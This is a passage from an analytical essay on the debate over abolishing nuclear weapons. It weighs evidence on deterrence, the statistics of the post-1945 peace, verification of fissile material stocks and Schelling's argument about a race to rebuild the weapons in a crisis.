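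Kargil and the 1969 border clashes between China and the Soviet Union refute the claim that nuclear states never fight each other. They do not refute the weaker claim that nuclear states never fight all-out wars with each other. The weaker claim matters most for Global Zero, since Waltz feared a third world war, not a border war. But it is much harder to test, because all-out wars between major powers were also rare before 1945, so a long time must pass without one before their absence is informative.

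Sagan and Waltz also disagreed about Hitler. Waltz pointed out that the First World War had not stopped Europe from fighting again 21 years later. Sagan called this "apolitical political science", because it treated the Second World War as something states stumbled into and left out a leader who wanted to master Europe and did not fear the consequences. Waltz had considered Hitler in 1981, when he thought that Hitler's calculations between 1936 and 1939 were realistic, that a threat of massive destruction in Germany would almost surely have stopped him, and that his generals might otherwise have disobeyed. Nobody can test these claims about what Hitler and his generals would have done. Sagan conceded that he would want the United States to keep its arsenal if it faced a leader like Hitler, but in 2010 he saw no such threat from Russia or China. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022,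 fewer people would agree with him about Russia, whatever they think of the comparison with Hitler.

Sagan's other objections concern dangers that Waltz left out. He complained that Waltz's essay never mentions terrorism. He also recalled the close calls of the Cold War and expected new nuclear states to have more of them. Both points are consistent with deterrence working between governments, but they show that a nuclear explosion can still happen.

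### "Less Than Zero"

In early 2011 Josef Joffe, editor of the German weekly *Die Zeit*, and James Davis, a political scientist at the University of St. Gallen, attacked Global Zero in *Foreign Affairs*. According to Stanford FSI's *Josef Joffe in Foreign Affairs*, they predicted that the campaign would fail, as earlier attempts at disarmament had, because strategic logic and state interest would prevail. Their article, "Less Than Zero", also argued that success would be dangerous. They wrote that the correlation between nuclear weapons and peace among the great powers was "perfect" and had lasted 65 years. Without the threat that escalation could end in nuclear war, governments might be less afraid to begin escalating.

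*In Support of Zero*, a reply in the same journal by Global Zero's coordinators Blair, Brown and Burt, pointed out that during the same period democracy had spread, economies had come to depend on one another, and conquering territory had become less rewarding. Because nuclear weapons and these other changes coincided over the same 65 years, the correlation cannot show which of them kept the peace. This is a sound objection to Joffe and Davis's statistic, but it does not show that the other changes prevented war. Trade also tied the European powers closely together before 1914, and they still went to war.

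Blair and colleagues then questioned the historical claim by imagining that the great powers had possessed nuclear weapons before 1945. The world wars might not have happened, or they might have been nuclear. The Cold War also came closer to disaster than its outcome suggests. One night in June 1980, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to wake President Carter, tell him that thousands of Soviet weapons were on their way, and recommend retaliation. Then he learned that it was a false alarm, which a faulty computer chip had caused.

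The two sides also argued about how many weapons deterrence needs. Joffe and Davis saw "mutual safety" in large numbers, because an enemy can destroy ten missiles in a surprise attack more easily than a thousand. Waltz had rejected this reasoning in 1981, agreeing with the disarmers on this point. Blair and colleagues noted that in the mid-1980s, when the superpowers together had more than 70,000 weapons, Washington still feared a disarming first strike, because its command centres and communications would quickly have collapsed. In an earlier *Foreign Affairs* article, "Smaller and Safer", Blair et al. (2010) ran computer simulations of nuclear exchanges between the United States and Russia and concluded that each country could go down to 500 warheads, and take them all off alert, without upsetting deterrence.

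Joffe and Davis's best reply was that anyone who recommends 500 warheads because they preserve mutual deterrence has accepted that peace rests on mutual deterrence, and that the rest was "haggling over how much is enough". Evidence that small arsenals are stable supports keeping small arsenals, but it doesn't show what would deter an attack once the last 500 warheads were gone. Blair and colleagues thought that the knowledge of how to rebuild the weapons would deter one, at least by a state that had secretly built a bomb. Their argument is about nuclear attack, so it doesn't address Waltz's fear of a conventional one.

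### Illustration: 81 years without a major-power war

The long peace between major powers since 1945 could be due to luck. Suppose that wars between major powers occur at random, at an average of two a century, and that nuclear weapons make no difference. The expected number of such wars in the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 is then 0.02 × 81 = 1.62. If each war is independent of the others, the chance of having none is e^(−1.62), or about 20 per cent.

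If Waltz is right that nuclear weapons made these wars impossible, the chance of seeing none was 100 per cent, five times what it would be if the weapons had no effect. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally probable should now favour Waltz by five to one. The record supports Waltz, but it equally supports any other explanation that would also have ended such wars.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate, which depends on what counts as a major-power war. *The Long Peace* (Siverson and Ward, 2002) lists ten interstate wars since 1816 with a major power on each side, including two brief wars between Japan and the Soviet Union in 1938 and 1939. The tenth is Korea, where American, British and French troops fought China, so by this count major powers have fought each other since 1945. At the other extreme, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset,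 2019) estimates that we should expect one war every 161 years with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, which had about 16.6 million.

| What counts | Rate without any effect of nuclear weapons | Chance of the record from 1945 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A war as deadly in battle as the Second World War | One in 161 years (Clauset) | About 60% for no war |
| The illustration's major-power war | Two a century | About 20% for no war |
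| Any war with major powers on both sides | Nine between 1816 and 1945 (Siverson and Ward's list) | About 2% for one war at most |

The long peace is thus unremarkable as a period without world wars but quite surprising as a period without any war between major powers. An estimate by the political scientist Jack Levy makes it look even more surprising. Based on five centuries of history, he put the chance of 44 years without a great-power war at about 0.005, which implies a rate of roughly twelve wars a century.

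Siverson and Ward thought such figures were misleading. They counted how often pairs of major powers had stayed at peace for 42 years, the length they gave the Cold War. About a third of the years of peace between major powers fell into runs that long. Britain and France went 125 years without fighting each other, despite arms races and a British fear of invasion so serious that Britain lined its coast with forts. But peace within one pair is much more likely than peace among all the pairs at once, which is what people find remarkable about the years since 1945.

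Their other argument, which deals with this better, is that there were fewer major powers after 1945 and so fewer pairs that could fight. There were an average of 11.8 pairs a year from 1947 to 2000, against 19.9 from 1871 to 1913. The illustration ignores this because it treats every year alike. By their count, the years from 1947 to 1989 were more warlike than 1816 to 1913, with 99 months of war between pairs of major powers against 78. But all 99 months come from the Korean War, and China had no nuclear weapons until 1964, so they are not evidence against Waltz's claim, which is about pairs of nuclear states.

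The assumption of a constant rate is also open to dispute. Clauset tested it on the 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003 with at least a thousand battle deaths. He simulated many histories by keeping the dates of the wars and drawing each war's size at random from the historical sizes. A stretch like the one from 1940 to 2003, which had only five large wars in 64 years, appeared in 62 per cent of the simulated histories. A few enormous wars account for most battle deaths, so long quiet periods between them are normal even if nothing about the world has changed.

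Clauset ruled out only a dramatic shift. He estimated that the postwar pattern would have to continue for about a hundred years beyond 2003 before it could be distinguished from chance, so his test is weak evidence about whether a smaller change has occurred. The test also covers wars between all states, most of which have never had nuclear weapons.

Other statisticians have studied much the same records and disagree with one another. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, cites Cirillo and Taleb for the view that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) points to studies that do find a decline in war over time. According to *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026), an analysis of the same 95 wars found that the pattern of battle deaths did change, most probably around 1950. That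 date fits Waltz's argument, since the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949, but it also fits several other explanations. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) reports that the gaps between conflicts from 1816 to 2014 follow a power law, in which very long gaps are more common than a constant rate would allow. If this holds for wars between major powers, the peace is less surprising than the 20 per cent figure suggests.

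### Comparing pairs of states

Researchers can also compare pairs of states that have nuclear weapons with pairs that do not, which provides far more data than world wars alone. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) used every pair of states in the international system and distinguished war from lower levels of conflict. When both states had nuclear weapons, war between them was much less likely, but they took more risks in smaller disputes. When only one had them, both disputes and war were more likely. These findings partly support both Waltz and those who feared that nuclear weapons would embolden the states that had them.

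Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, noted that earlier work implied that pairs of nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. That figure is not credible, because standard statistical models tend to produce such numbers when one of the groups contains almost no wars. Using methods they thought more appropriate, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs, and no more or less prone to low-level conflict. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but not more war. They suggested that states widen their interests after acquiring nuclear weapons.

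"Not significantly less likely" does not mean "equally likely". Bailo and Goldsmith counted only 44 pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons at some time between 1954 and 2010. These pairs supplied 1,115 yearly observations, compared with more than 513,000 from pairs in which neither state had them. With so few observations and so rare an event, even a large effect could fail to reach statistical significance.

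The comparison group is a further problem. On Bailo and Goldsmith's scale of conflict, where the worst cases score 7, pairs of nuclear states averaged 0.25 and pairs without nuclear weapons averaged 0.01. This gap is weak evidence that nuclear weapons cause conflict, because most pairs without them, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have nothing to fight about, whereas India and Pakistan, who averaged 3.54, had fought three wars before they tested nuclear weapons. Britain and France, also a nuclear pair, scored zero.

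Bailo and Goldsmith tested the "stability–instability paradox", the idea that rivals who feel sure that neither will start a nuclear war are freer to fight smaller ones. They studied three rivalries (India and Pakistan, China and India, North Korea and the United States). For each, they combined data from other pairs of countries into an artificial pair that resembled the rivalry before both sides had the bomb, then used it to estimate what would have happened without nuclear weapons. Only one of the three rivalries behaved as the idea predicts. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023), a reanalysis of Bell and Miller's data, likewise found little robust evidence that the bomb makes its owners more aggressive, but it did find that other states were less likely to target them in military disputes.

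There is fair evidence that nuclear weapons discourage attacks on the states that have them. But these studies mostly measure disputes and small clashes, because those are frequent enough to count. The debate over Global Zero is about world wars, and there have been only two. Some of the fighting may also have moved elsewhere. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided war with each other but supported opposing sides in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added indirect conflict to the data and found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it.

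### May 2025, Ukraine and Iran

The most serious recent fighting between two nuclear powers began after gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir, in April 2025. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. The two countries then attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft, and India hit Pakistani air bases, before a ceasefire on 10 May. The known death toll was well below Kargil's and far below the thousand battle deaths that researchers usually require to call a conflict a war.

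Waltz would have pointed out that the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan ended in four days. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a study of India's approach to crises with Pakistan, holds that nuclear deterrence has undoubtedly helped to prevent a full-scale war between the two countries since 1998. But it also describes India's responses as growing more intense across the crises of 2016, 2019 and 2025. India refused to cross the Line of Control during the 1999 Kargil war, but in 2025 it bombed air bases deep inside Pakistan. Waltz expected new nuclear states to learn the limits that the weapons place on their behaviour. India seems to have learned that those limits are wider than it once thought, and neither side can find out exactly where they are without crossing them.

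Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 contradicts Waltz's 2010 claim that countries with nuclear weapons "do not launch major conventional attacks on other countries, let alone nuclear ones". The part about conventional attacks was already untrue when he wrote it. He mentions in the same essay that the United States had invaded six weak states in twenty years, and *Counting Wars in Nuclear Monopoly*, which catalogues wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states, includes the American wars in Vietnam and Iraq. Ukraine had given up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia's own arsenal did not make Russia cautious towards Ukraine.

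The confrontation between Russia and NATO, however, has gone much as Waltz would have predicted. NATO governments armed Ukraine on a large scale but did not send forces to fight, and Russia did not attack the bases in NATO countries that the weapons passed through. Fear of nuclear war was an important reason for this restraint. It probably prevented a wider war, but it also allowed Russia to wage war on Ukraine without facing NATO's armies.

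Russia's nuclear weapons did not protect all of its own territory either. Ukrainian troops crossed the border in August 2024 and held part of the Kursk region for months, and Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. Iran fired missiles directly at Israel in 2024 and again in 2025. In both cases, a state without nuclear weapons correctly judged that a nuclear power would not respond to a limited attack by destroying the attacker's cities. Waltz had argued that a slight risk of enormous damage is enough to deter, but these governments accepted that risk.

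American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities fit Waltz's view better. He asked in 2010 how any state could hope to deter the United States without nuclear weapons. Nobody has bombed North Korea, which has them, while Iran had only a programme. But Iran was attacked because of that programme, so trying to get nuclear weapons made it less safe before having them could have made it safer. Waltz's case for an Iranian bomb assumed that Iran's enemies would let it finish building one.

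### Illustration: rare nuclear war against frequent conventional war

Even if nuclear weapons prevent world wars, they may not be worth keeping. Waltz wrote in 1981 that someone who feared the world's destruction might prefer a world where great powers had no nuclear weapons and fought more often but did less damage. He thought that choice had disappeared once the United States built the bomb, but Global Zero proposed to restore it.

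Suppose that without nuclear weapons there would be one conventional world war a century, killing 60 million people, roughly as many as the Second World War. That averages 600,000 deaths a year. Suppose that with nuclear weapons there would be no such wars, but some annual risk of a nuclear war that killed a billion people. The expected deaths are equal if that risk is 0.06 per cent a year (600,000 divided by a billion), or about 6 per cent over a century. If the true risk is higher, nuclear weapons kill more people on average than they save.

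Nobody can measure a risk that small, but some people have tried to forecast it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) cites a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In October 2022 the median forecast of about thirty experts and forecasters with strong records was a 2 per cent chance that a nuclear war would kill at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050. Spread evenly over the period, this is about 0.07 per cent a year. That is almost exactly the risk at which the two sides balance in the illustration, for almost the same war, so these forecasts leave it unclear whether deterrence is worth its danger.

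Small changes in the assumptions can change the result in either direction. The calculation assumes that nuclear weapons prevent every world war. If they prevent only half, the acceptable risk falls to 0.03 per cent. But the world also has more than three times as many people as in 1940. If deaths grew in proportion, a conventional world war would now kill around 200 million people, and the acceptable risk would rise to about 0.2 per cent. Clauset saw little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population, but weapons have also improved since 1945. Waltz would also dispute the estimate of a billion deaths in a nuclear war. He expected leaders to stop after a few warheads, which would make nuclear war far less deadly on average and a higher risk acceptable.

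Counting expected deaths also treats one war that kills a billion people as equal to about seventeen that kill 60 million each. Europe and Japan recovered from the Second World War within a generation. Recovery from a nuclear war that killed a billion might take far longer or never come, so anyone who cares about later generations should accept much less risk than 0.06 per cent.

Finally, the illustration assumes that a world without nuclear weapons would have no risk of nuclear war. The great powers would still know how to build the weapons, and a long conventional war would give them strong reason to do so. No nuclear weapons existed when the Second World War began, but two cities had been destroyed by them when it ended. If another world war could follow the same course, abolition would restore the risk of a major conventional war while leaving some risk of a nuclear one.

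## Could hidden weapons be found?

So far the argument has assumed that governments would keep an agreement to give up nuclear weapons. Waltz asked what a nuclear country with sensible leaders would do after such an agreement, and answered "in one word: cheat". Warheads are small and easy to move, so he thought nobody could police a ban. Some governments would be tempted to keep a few weapons, and since some might, all would have a strong incentive to do the same.

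Schelling reached a similar conclusion without assuming bad intentions. Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, in practice plutonium or highly enriched uranium. He believed a "responsible" government would make sure it had some in a war or crisis, and would have to assume that other responsible governments were doing the same.

Both men claimed that inspectors could not find a small hidden stock of weapons and that governments would want one. The evidence for these two claims is quite different. A few warheads are clearly hard to find, but that matters much less if few governments want to hide them.

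### Why a government might cheat

Waltz's reasoning applies even to a government that seeks no advantage and is only afraid. Let p be the chance that a rival has kept some weapons, and L the government's loss if it faces them with none of its own. Let q be the chance that someone exposes a stock the government has hidden, and C the harm to the government if that happens. If a stock of its own would remove the danger, the government gains by hiding one when pL is greater than qC.

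Suppose L is ten times C. If q is one half, the government will cheat once it thinks there is more than a 5 per cent chance that its rival has cheated. If q is only 5 per cent, a suspicion of half a per cent is enough. The rival can reason in the same way, so each government's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid. Good verification therefore makes cheating riskier and also gives each side less reason to suspect the other. But Waltz's argument also requires L to be large, which depends on what a hidden stock would let its owner do, and some suspicion to exist at the start.

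The best historical evidence for him is the Soviet biological weapons programme. Tertrais (2010) recalled in *The Illogic of Zero* that Moscow set up a new organisation to develop modified pathogens immediately after the 1972 convention banned the production of biological weapons. A great power signed a ban on a whole class of weapons and broke it on a large scale. However, the convention had no inspectors, so the risk of exposure was lower than it would be under any serious agreement on nuclear weapons.

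Japan is evidence that a government can have enemies and the means to build nuclear weapons without building them. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) records that Japan owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, including 8.6 tonnes held at home, enough for about a thousand weapons. But Japan relies on the American nuclear umbrella, and nuclear zero would take that away.

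### Why past production is the hard part

Verifying the destruction of declared warheads looks feasible. *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (Perkovich and Acton, 2009) described the usual scheme, in which each state lists its warheads and their locations. Inspectors tag the containers, check a random sample, and follow the containers to a dismantling plant, where they monitor the perimeter and gates. The recovered material then goes under international safeguards.

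The main technical difficulty is that no government will let foreigners look inside a warhead. Researchers have therefore developed "information barriers", which take a radiation reading but show the inspector only a green or red light. Someone still has to define what counts as a warhead, and Perkovich and Acton doubted that Syria or Saudi Arabia would accept Israel's own definition. They thought these problems could be solved, although no state had yet verified the whole process for even one warhead.

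None of this would expose warheads or material that a government had left off its list. To check for those, inspectors would have to work out how much fissile material the country had ever made, subtract what it had used or lost, and compare the result with what it could show them. The production records go back to the 1940s. Some are missing, and early managers cared more about making bombs quickly than about measuring waste.

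American and British audits between 1994 and 2002 show how large the discrepancies can be even when a government checks its own stocks. American records implied 102.3 tonnes of plutonium, but the measured stock was 99.5 tonnes. For uranium-235, the isotope that makes uranium usable in weapons, the figures were 623.5 and 620.3 tonnes. Perkovich and Acton estimated that the missing material would make around a thousand warheads. Britain found 0.29 tonnes more plutonium than its records showed. Fetter (1996), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, saw no evidence that anyone had lost or stolen the American plutonium, and attributed the discrepancy to errors in measurement and record-keeping.

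Foreign inspectors would know less than these auditors did. Perkovich and Acton estimate that the United States used more than 3.4 tonnes of plutonium and 10 tonnes of uranium-235 in nuclear tests alone, and nobody can now check those amounts. Material used in reactors or lost in waste would probably add much more. A former Chinese nuclear official told Perkovich or Acton that the uncertainty in American and Russian production was larger than everything China had ever produced.

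### Illustration: a 1 per cent error

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, publishes the standard estimates of the world's stocks of fissile material. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (IPFM, 2026) estimates that about 140 tonnes of plutonium and 1,100 tonnes of highly enriched uranium were in weapons or available for them at the start of 2025. Most of the uranium is 90 to 93 per cent uranium-235, according to *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* (Friess, Kütt and colleagues, 2025).

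If inspectors could account for all of this to within 1 per cent, the number of weapons that could be hidden within that error would depend on how much material each one needs. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. Fetter assumed that an experienced nuclear power would need about half as much.

| Material | Stock | 1 per cent of it | Weapons, at the IAEA's amounts | Weapons, at Fetter's amounts |
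|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 140 tonnes | 1.4 tonnes | 175 (8 kg each) | 350 (4 kg each) |
| Highly enriched uranium | 1,100 tonnes | 11 tonnes, with about 10 tonnes of uranium-235 | 400 (25 kg each) | about 830 (12 kg each) |
| Both | | | about 575 | about 1,180 |

Even on the more cautious count, cheaters could hide nearly as many weapons as China has today within a 1 per cent accounting error. This is an upper limit on what they could keep without being exposed by the accounts, not an estimate of what anyone would keep.

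An accuracy of 1 per cent is also optimistic. The discrepancy in the American audit was about 0.5 per cent for uranium but 2.7 per cent for plutonium, and it was 9 per cent for British plutonium. The error comes from everything a country has ever produced, so it does not shrink when the country disposes of material.

Outsiders can only estimate how much weapons material Russia has. SIPRI (2026) puts its military plutonium at 88 tonnes, plus or minus 8, and Friess and colleagues put its weapons uranium at 672 tonnes, plus or minus 120. By the IAEA's figures for the material needed for one weapon, the two margins together equal about 5,400 weapons. Honest declarations and inspections would narrow the margins a great deal, but it is hard to see how they could reduce them to a handful of weapons.

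### What has changed since 1996

In 1996, Fetter doubted that inspectors could confirm past production of fissile material to better than 5 or 10 per cent. A 5 per cent error corresponded to about 5,000 weapons in the United States or Russia, about 100 in Britain, France or China, and about five in Israel or India. His table put the world's military stocks at enough for 200,000 weapons, so a 5 per cent error worldwide came to 10,000. Five per cent of today's military stocks would come to about 5,900 weapons. The figure is lower mainly because the United States and Russia have diluted some material and set more aside, but the accounts are no more certain, because how much the two countries once produced is still in doubt.

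Research has improved the accounting somewhat. Fetter had helped develop "nuclear archaeology", which uses physical traces in old plants to check what their owners say they produced. For example, the isotopes that build up in a reactor's graphite core show roughly how much plutonium the reactor made. Perkovich and Acton noted that most weapons plutonium came from graphite reactors, but that the techniques were much less accurate for enrichment plants and for heavy-water reactors, which made up 11 of the world's 45 production reactors.

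Enrichment matters more, because uranium accounts for about 70 per cent of the weapons in the illustration. A 2014 study of France's Pierrelatte plant, cited by Friess and colleagues, suggests that the plant may have run for less time and at a lower capacity than outsiders had assumed. France would then have 6 to 10 tonnes of weapons uranium instead of 25, a difference large enough for more than 500 weapons at the IAEA's amount per weapon. The study shows that research can correct a large error, though experts may have been making this one for decades.

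Governments have become less open. Fetter wanted the nuclear powers to begin declaring their stocks at once, because uncertainties that matter little while arsenals are large would matter much more once they were small. But China stopped reporting its civilian plutonium after 2016. In October 2025 Russia formally left an agreement with the United States on disposing of surplus weapons plutonium. According to SIPRI, the status of 25 tonnes that Russia had promised not to use is now uncertain. Governments declare roughly 379 tonnes of plutonium as civilian, but only about 146 tonnes are under international safeguards, and a competent state could make weapons from the rest.

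### South Africa

South Africa is the one country that has built nuclear weapons, given them up and convinced the world that it had none left. It had six bombs and was working on a seventh when it began to dismantle them in secret in July 1990. It also destroyed many of the documents. It joined the NPT a year later, but President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme only in March 1993. The government then gave the IAEA a history of the programme and a list of the people who had worked on it, and let inspectors go wherever they asked.

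The accounts still did not quite balance. More uranium-235 seemed to have gone into the enrichment plant than had come out, because the plant had kept poor records of how much remained in its waste. Inspectors could have settled much of the doubt by testing 370 tonnes of waste in some 600 cylinders, but the IAEA decided that this was not worth the expense. It concluded from the plant's handwritten operating records that South Africa's figures were consistent with what the plant could have produced.

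South Africa's case is therefore good evidence against the claim that governments will never accept imperfect verification. It is weaker evidence against Waltz, whose argument starts from fear, because South Africa had no nuclear-armed enemy. Its leaders worried mainly about who would control the bombs during the transition to majority rule. Its stock of nuclear material was also small, at a few hundred kilograms, or about a thousandth of what the largest nuclear powers hold.

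Openness may count for less where suspicion is greater. Perkovich and Acton asked whether Arab states, Iran and Pakistan would believe Israel had disarmed if inspectors felt it was hiding nothing. Iraq's experience suggests they might not. Iraq had not revived its nuclear programme by early 2003, and inspectors there reported no evidence that it had, but the United States invaded anyway.

### Whistle-blowers

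Schelling was pessimistic about detection, but he thought that fear of a whistle-blower could put a cheater's success in doubt. Supporters of disarmament have built on this idea by proposing laws that would require citizens to report violations to an international body, protect those who did, and grant them asylum abroad. Some would also offer large rewards.

Relying on informers is attractive because one is enough to expose a hidden stock. If 100 people know of the stock, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in any year, the chance that at least one reports it within ten years is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. But a government would choose these people for their loyalty and could threaten their families, so each person's chance of reporting it might be far lower.

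Insiders have a mixed record of exposing hidden weapons programmes. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995, and his information transformed the inspections in Iraq. An insider also exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only after it had been running for many years, and Perkovich and Acton found that both sides of the debate cite the case. Fetter thought it unwise to rely on citizens in China, Russia, India or Israel to report violations until their governments became more open, and pointed out that even the United States had kept some illegal activities secret for years.

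Inspectors must also be able to act on an informer's report. They can search only where they have reason to look, and governments have been reluctant to allow such searches. When Perkovich and Acton wrote, no state had used its right under the Chemical Weapons Convention to demand a surprise inspection of another. North Korea had refused the only IAEA request for a special inspection that they knew of.

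### How much certainty would states need?

No arms control treaty has required perfect verification. When the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range missiles in 1987, American planners wanted to be sure they could detect about 50 hidden SS-20 missiles, which could have carried 150 warheads. Fewer hidden missiles would have made no military difference, because both countries had thousands of other weapons. Ford (2010), a former State Department official, argued that this tolerance disappears in a world that is supposed to have no nuclear weapons. Sixteen undetected warheads hardly matter between two large arsenals, but they could matter enormously if nobody else had any.

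Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, had also concluded in 1961 that inspection must become stricter as arsenals shrink. Perkovich and Acton were not convinced that this was true all the way to zero. Wiesner had assumed that distrust stays constant, but years of inspections that found nothing might reduce it. Fetter suggested to them that verification might need to be tightest at around 100 warheads, after which governments might have enough confidence to eliminate the rest. Perkovich and Acton cited the 1987 missile treaty as evidence that trust can grow, because its inspections were temporary even though the treaty was permanent. Later events weakened that example. The inspections ended in 2001, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty, accusing Russia of deploying a prohibited missile.

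Governments would also set different standards for verification. Perkovich and Acton expected many non-nuclear states to accept some uncertainty, since those states already live with thousands of warheads. Japan and South Korea would probably want more certainty, and powerful groups inside the nuclear states would demand perfection. Good enforcement could make up for some gaps in verification, but Perkovich and Acton called enforcement the harder and more important problem in *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification* (Carnegie Endowment, 2010). Finding a hidden weapon achieves little if the great powers cannot agree on how to respond.

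Tertrais, who opposed the goal of zero, conceded that if abolition became politically feasible, it would almost automatically become technically feasible. He argued that nuclear powers would agree to abolition only in an era of unprecedented cooperation, and that verification would then be "much more manageable than in today's world". Fetter, on the other side of the debate, had similarly expected disarmament to become possible once cheating no longer seemed "very likely or very important".

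If they are right, the difficulty of verification is a reason not to attempt zero while the great powers distrust one another, as they do now, but it is not a separate reason to reject zero as a distant goal. Good relations would also have to last. Fetter warned that the possibility of a hidden stock could destroy confidence if relations worsened for some other reason. The accounting errors would remain, and governments that had once been willing to overlook them would have to decide whether they were signs of hidden weapons.

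## Would states without nuclear weapons race to rebuild them in a crisis?

Even if every government kept its word and hid no warheads or material, the former nuclear powers would still have physicists, designs and, in most cases, reactors or enrichment plants. If war seemed near, each might fear that its rivals were about to start building weapons again. The result could be a reconstitution race, in which states compete to be the first to rebuild a capability they have given up. Perfect inspections would not remove this danger, because it comes from what governments could do next.

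### Schelling's "nervous world"

In 2009, Schelling looked through the new writing on disarmament and found nobody who explained why a world without nuclear weapons should be safer than a world with some, or who mentioned what would happen in a major war. Major wars had always occurred before nuclear weapons existed, though people might hope they no longer would.

Schelling maintained that "having the bomb" means having a schedule for producing weapons. On that definition, disarmament lengthens the schedule but doesn't abolish the bomb. If a world without nuclear weapons meant a world in which nobody could mobilise to build them, he wrote, "there can be no such world". The United States took about five years to build its first two weapons. After disarming, India might need only a few weeks because it has built them before, depending on how ready it kept its people and supplies.

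At the start of a major war, or as soon as one looked likely, every responsible government would have to assume that the others were mobilising to rebuild nuclear weapons, and would therefore do the same. Schelling described what the first to finish might do. It could bomb its enemies' nuclear facilities while it went on building, and demand surrender. It could threaten to bomb them unless they stopped work and let its inspectors or saboteurs search for laboratories, scientists and hidden material. It could also try to kill the enemy's leaders in a nuclear attack. He added that each of these would be "in the interest of self-defense", so his argument does not depend on any state being an aggressor.

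Governments would prepare for all this in peacetime. The United States, Russia, Israel, China and perhaps a dozen others would have plans to rebuild at short notice, hold practice drills, and keep lists of one another's facilities to attack. Every intelligence agency's first task would be to find those facilities. He wrote that the result would be "a nervous world" in which "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis, any war could become a nuclear war."

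Schelling first made the argument in 1962, in the *Foreign Affairs* article "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament". *Fewer Nukes Could Make the World Less Safe* (2016), a post on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It, quotes the article's central passage. Schelling wrote that "short of universal brain surgery" nothing could erase the memory of how to build weapons, and that even the most primitive war could be modernised "by rearmament as it goes along". Total disarmament could therefore make war less likely only by reducing the incentive to start one.

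Schelling developed this argument in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) excerpts at length. He noted that the United States was close to total disarmament in September 1939 by the standards of 1944, since almost none of the munitions it later used existed yet. This delayed its part in the war but did not prevent it. Between two states without nuclear weapons, he argued, a difference in how fast they could rebuild might be decisive, whether rebuilding took days or months. Nuclear facilities would become the most important targets, and an attacker could destroy them with ordinary explosives or commandos.

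His model for such a crisis was July 1914. A country took the same steps to prepare for war as to start one, so its enemies could not tell which it was doing. Russia could mobilise fully and threaten Germany, or mobilise only against Austria and be unable to switch to full mobilisation if Germany attacked. A government that restarted a plutonium plant as a precaution would face the same problem.

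*Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's thought, argues that he and his colleagues often read the history of surprise attacks and arms races too simply. The objection has some force here. Many historians believe that German leaders in 1914 wanted a war or willingly risked one. If they are right, railway timetables explain less about the war's outbreak than Schelling supposed. The Manhattan Project supports his argument better. The United States built the bomb largely because it feared that Germany would get one first, although Germany was nowhere near doing so, and it kept working on the bomb after Germany surrendered.

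Schelling's essay also contains some evidence against his argument. He counted about eight wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons, and nobody used them. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union left Afghanistan without victory. So a government can lose a war without turning to nuclear weapons it already has. But neither country was fighting for its survival, and neither feared that its opponent was about to build a bomb.

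### Why small differences matter most near zero

Charles Glaser examined the problem more systematically in "The Instability of Small Numbers Revisited", his chapter in Michael May's *Rebuilding the NPT Consensus*, which came out of a 2007 Stanford workshop. A hundred extra warheads on one side change very little when both states have large forces that would survive an attack, but if neither state has any, a single warhead might be enough for one to coerce the other. A state considering disarmament would therefore want to be sure that its rival had hidden no warheads and would not win a race to rebuild them.

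Glaser thought that the danger of breakout, meaning an open or secret departure from the agreement to gain the weapons first, depended on four things:

- whether the two states could rebuild at the same rate;
- how fast that rate was, since a head start is worth less when rebuilding is slow;
- how soon each would notice that the other had begun;
- whether each state's factories and laboratories could survive an attack.

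Suppose two states would each need six months to make a first nuclear weapon and could then make ten a month. One starts secretly, and the other notices after three months and starts at once. The first state would be the only nuclear power for three months and would have about thirty weapons before its rival had any. If both could make only one weapon a month, the first state would lead by about three weapons, but its lead would still last three months. Only earlier detection, or action by other states before the first weapon was ready, would shorten the three-month lead.

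Governments would find it very hard to satisfy all four conditions at once. They would have to coordinate their nuclear power industries, because a country with tonnes of separated plutonium, such as Japan, could start building weapons much sooner than one without. They would also have to let inspectors go anywhere relevant, and limit conventional forces that could destroy another country's factories. The United States, for example, would have to restrict the kind of bombers and missiles it used against Iran's nuclear plants.

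Some supporters of disarmament argue that exact equality is unnecessary because a government tempted to break out would be deterred by not knowing whether its rival had hidden weapons or would win the race. Glaser answered that a state which feels threatened wants to be confident of its own deterrent and will not rely on its enemy's uncertainty for its safety. Uncertainty about a rival's weapons and the outcome of a race will also frighten cautious governments.

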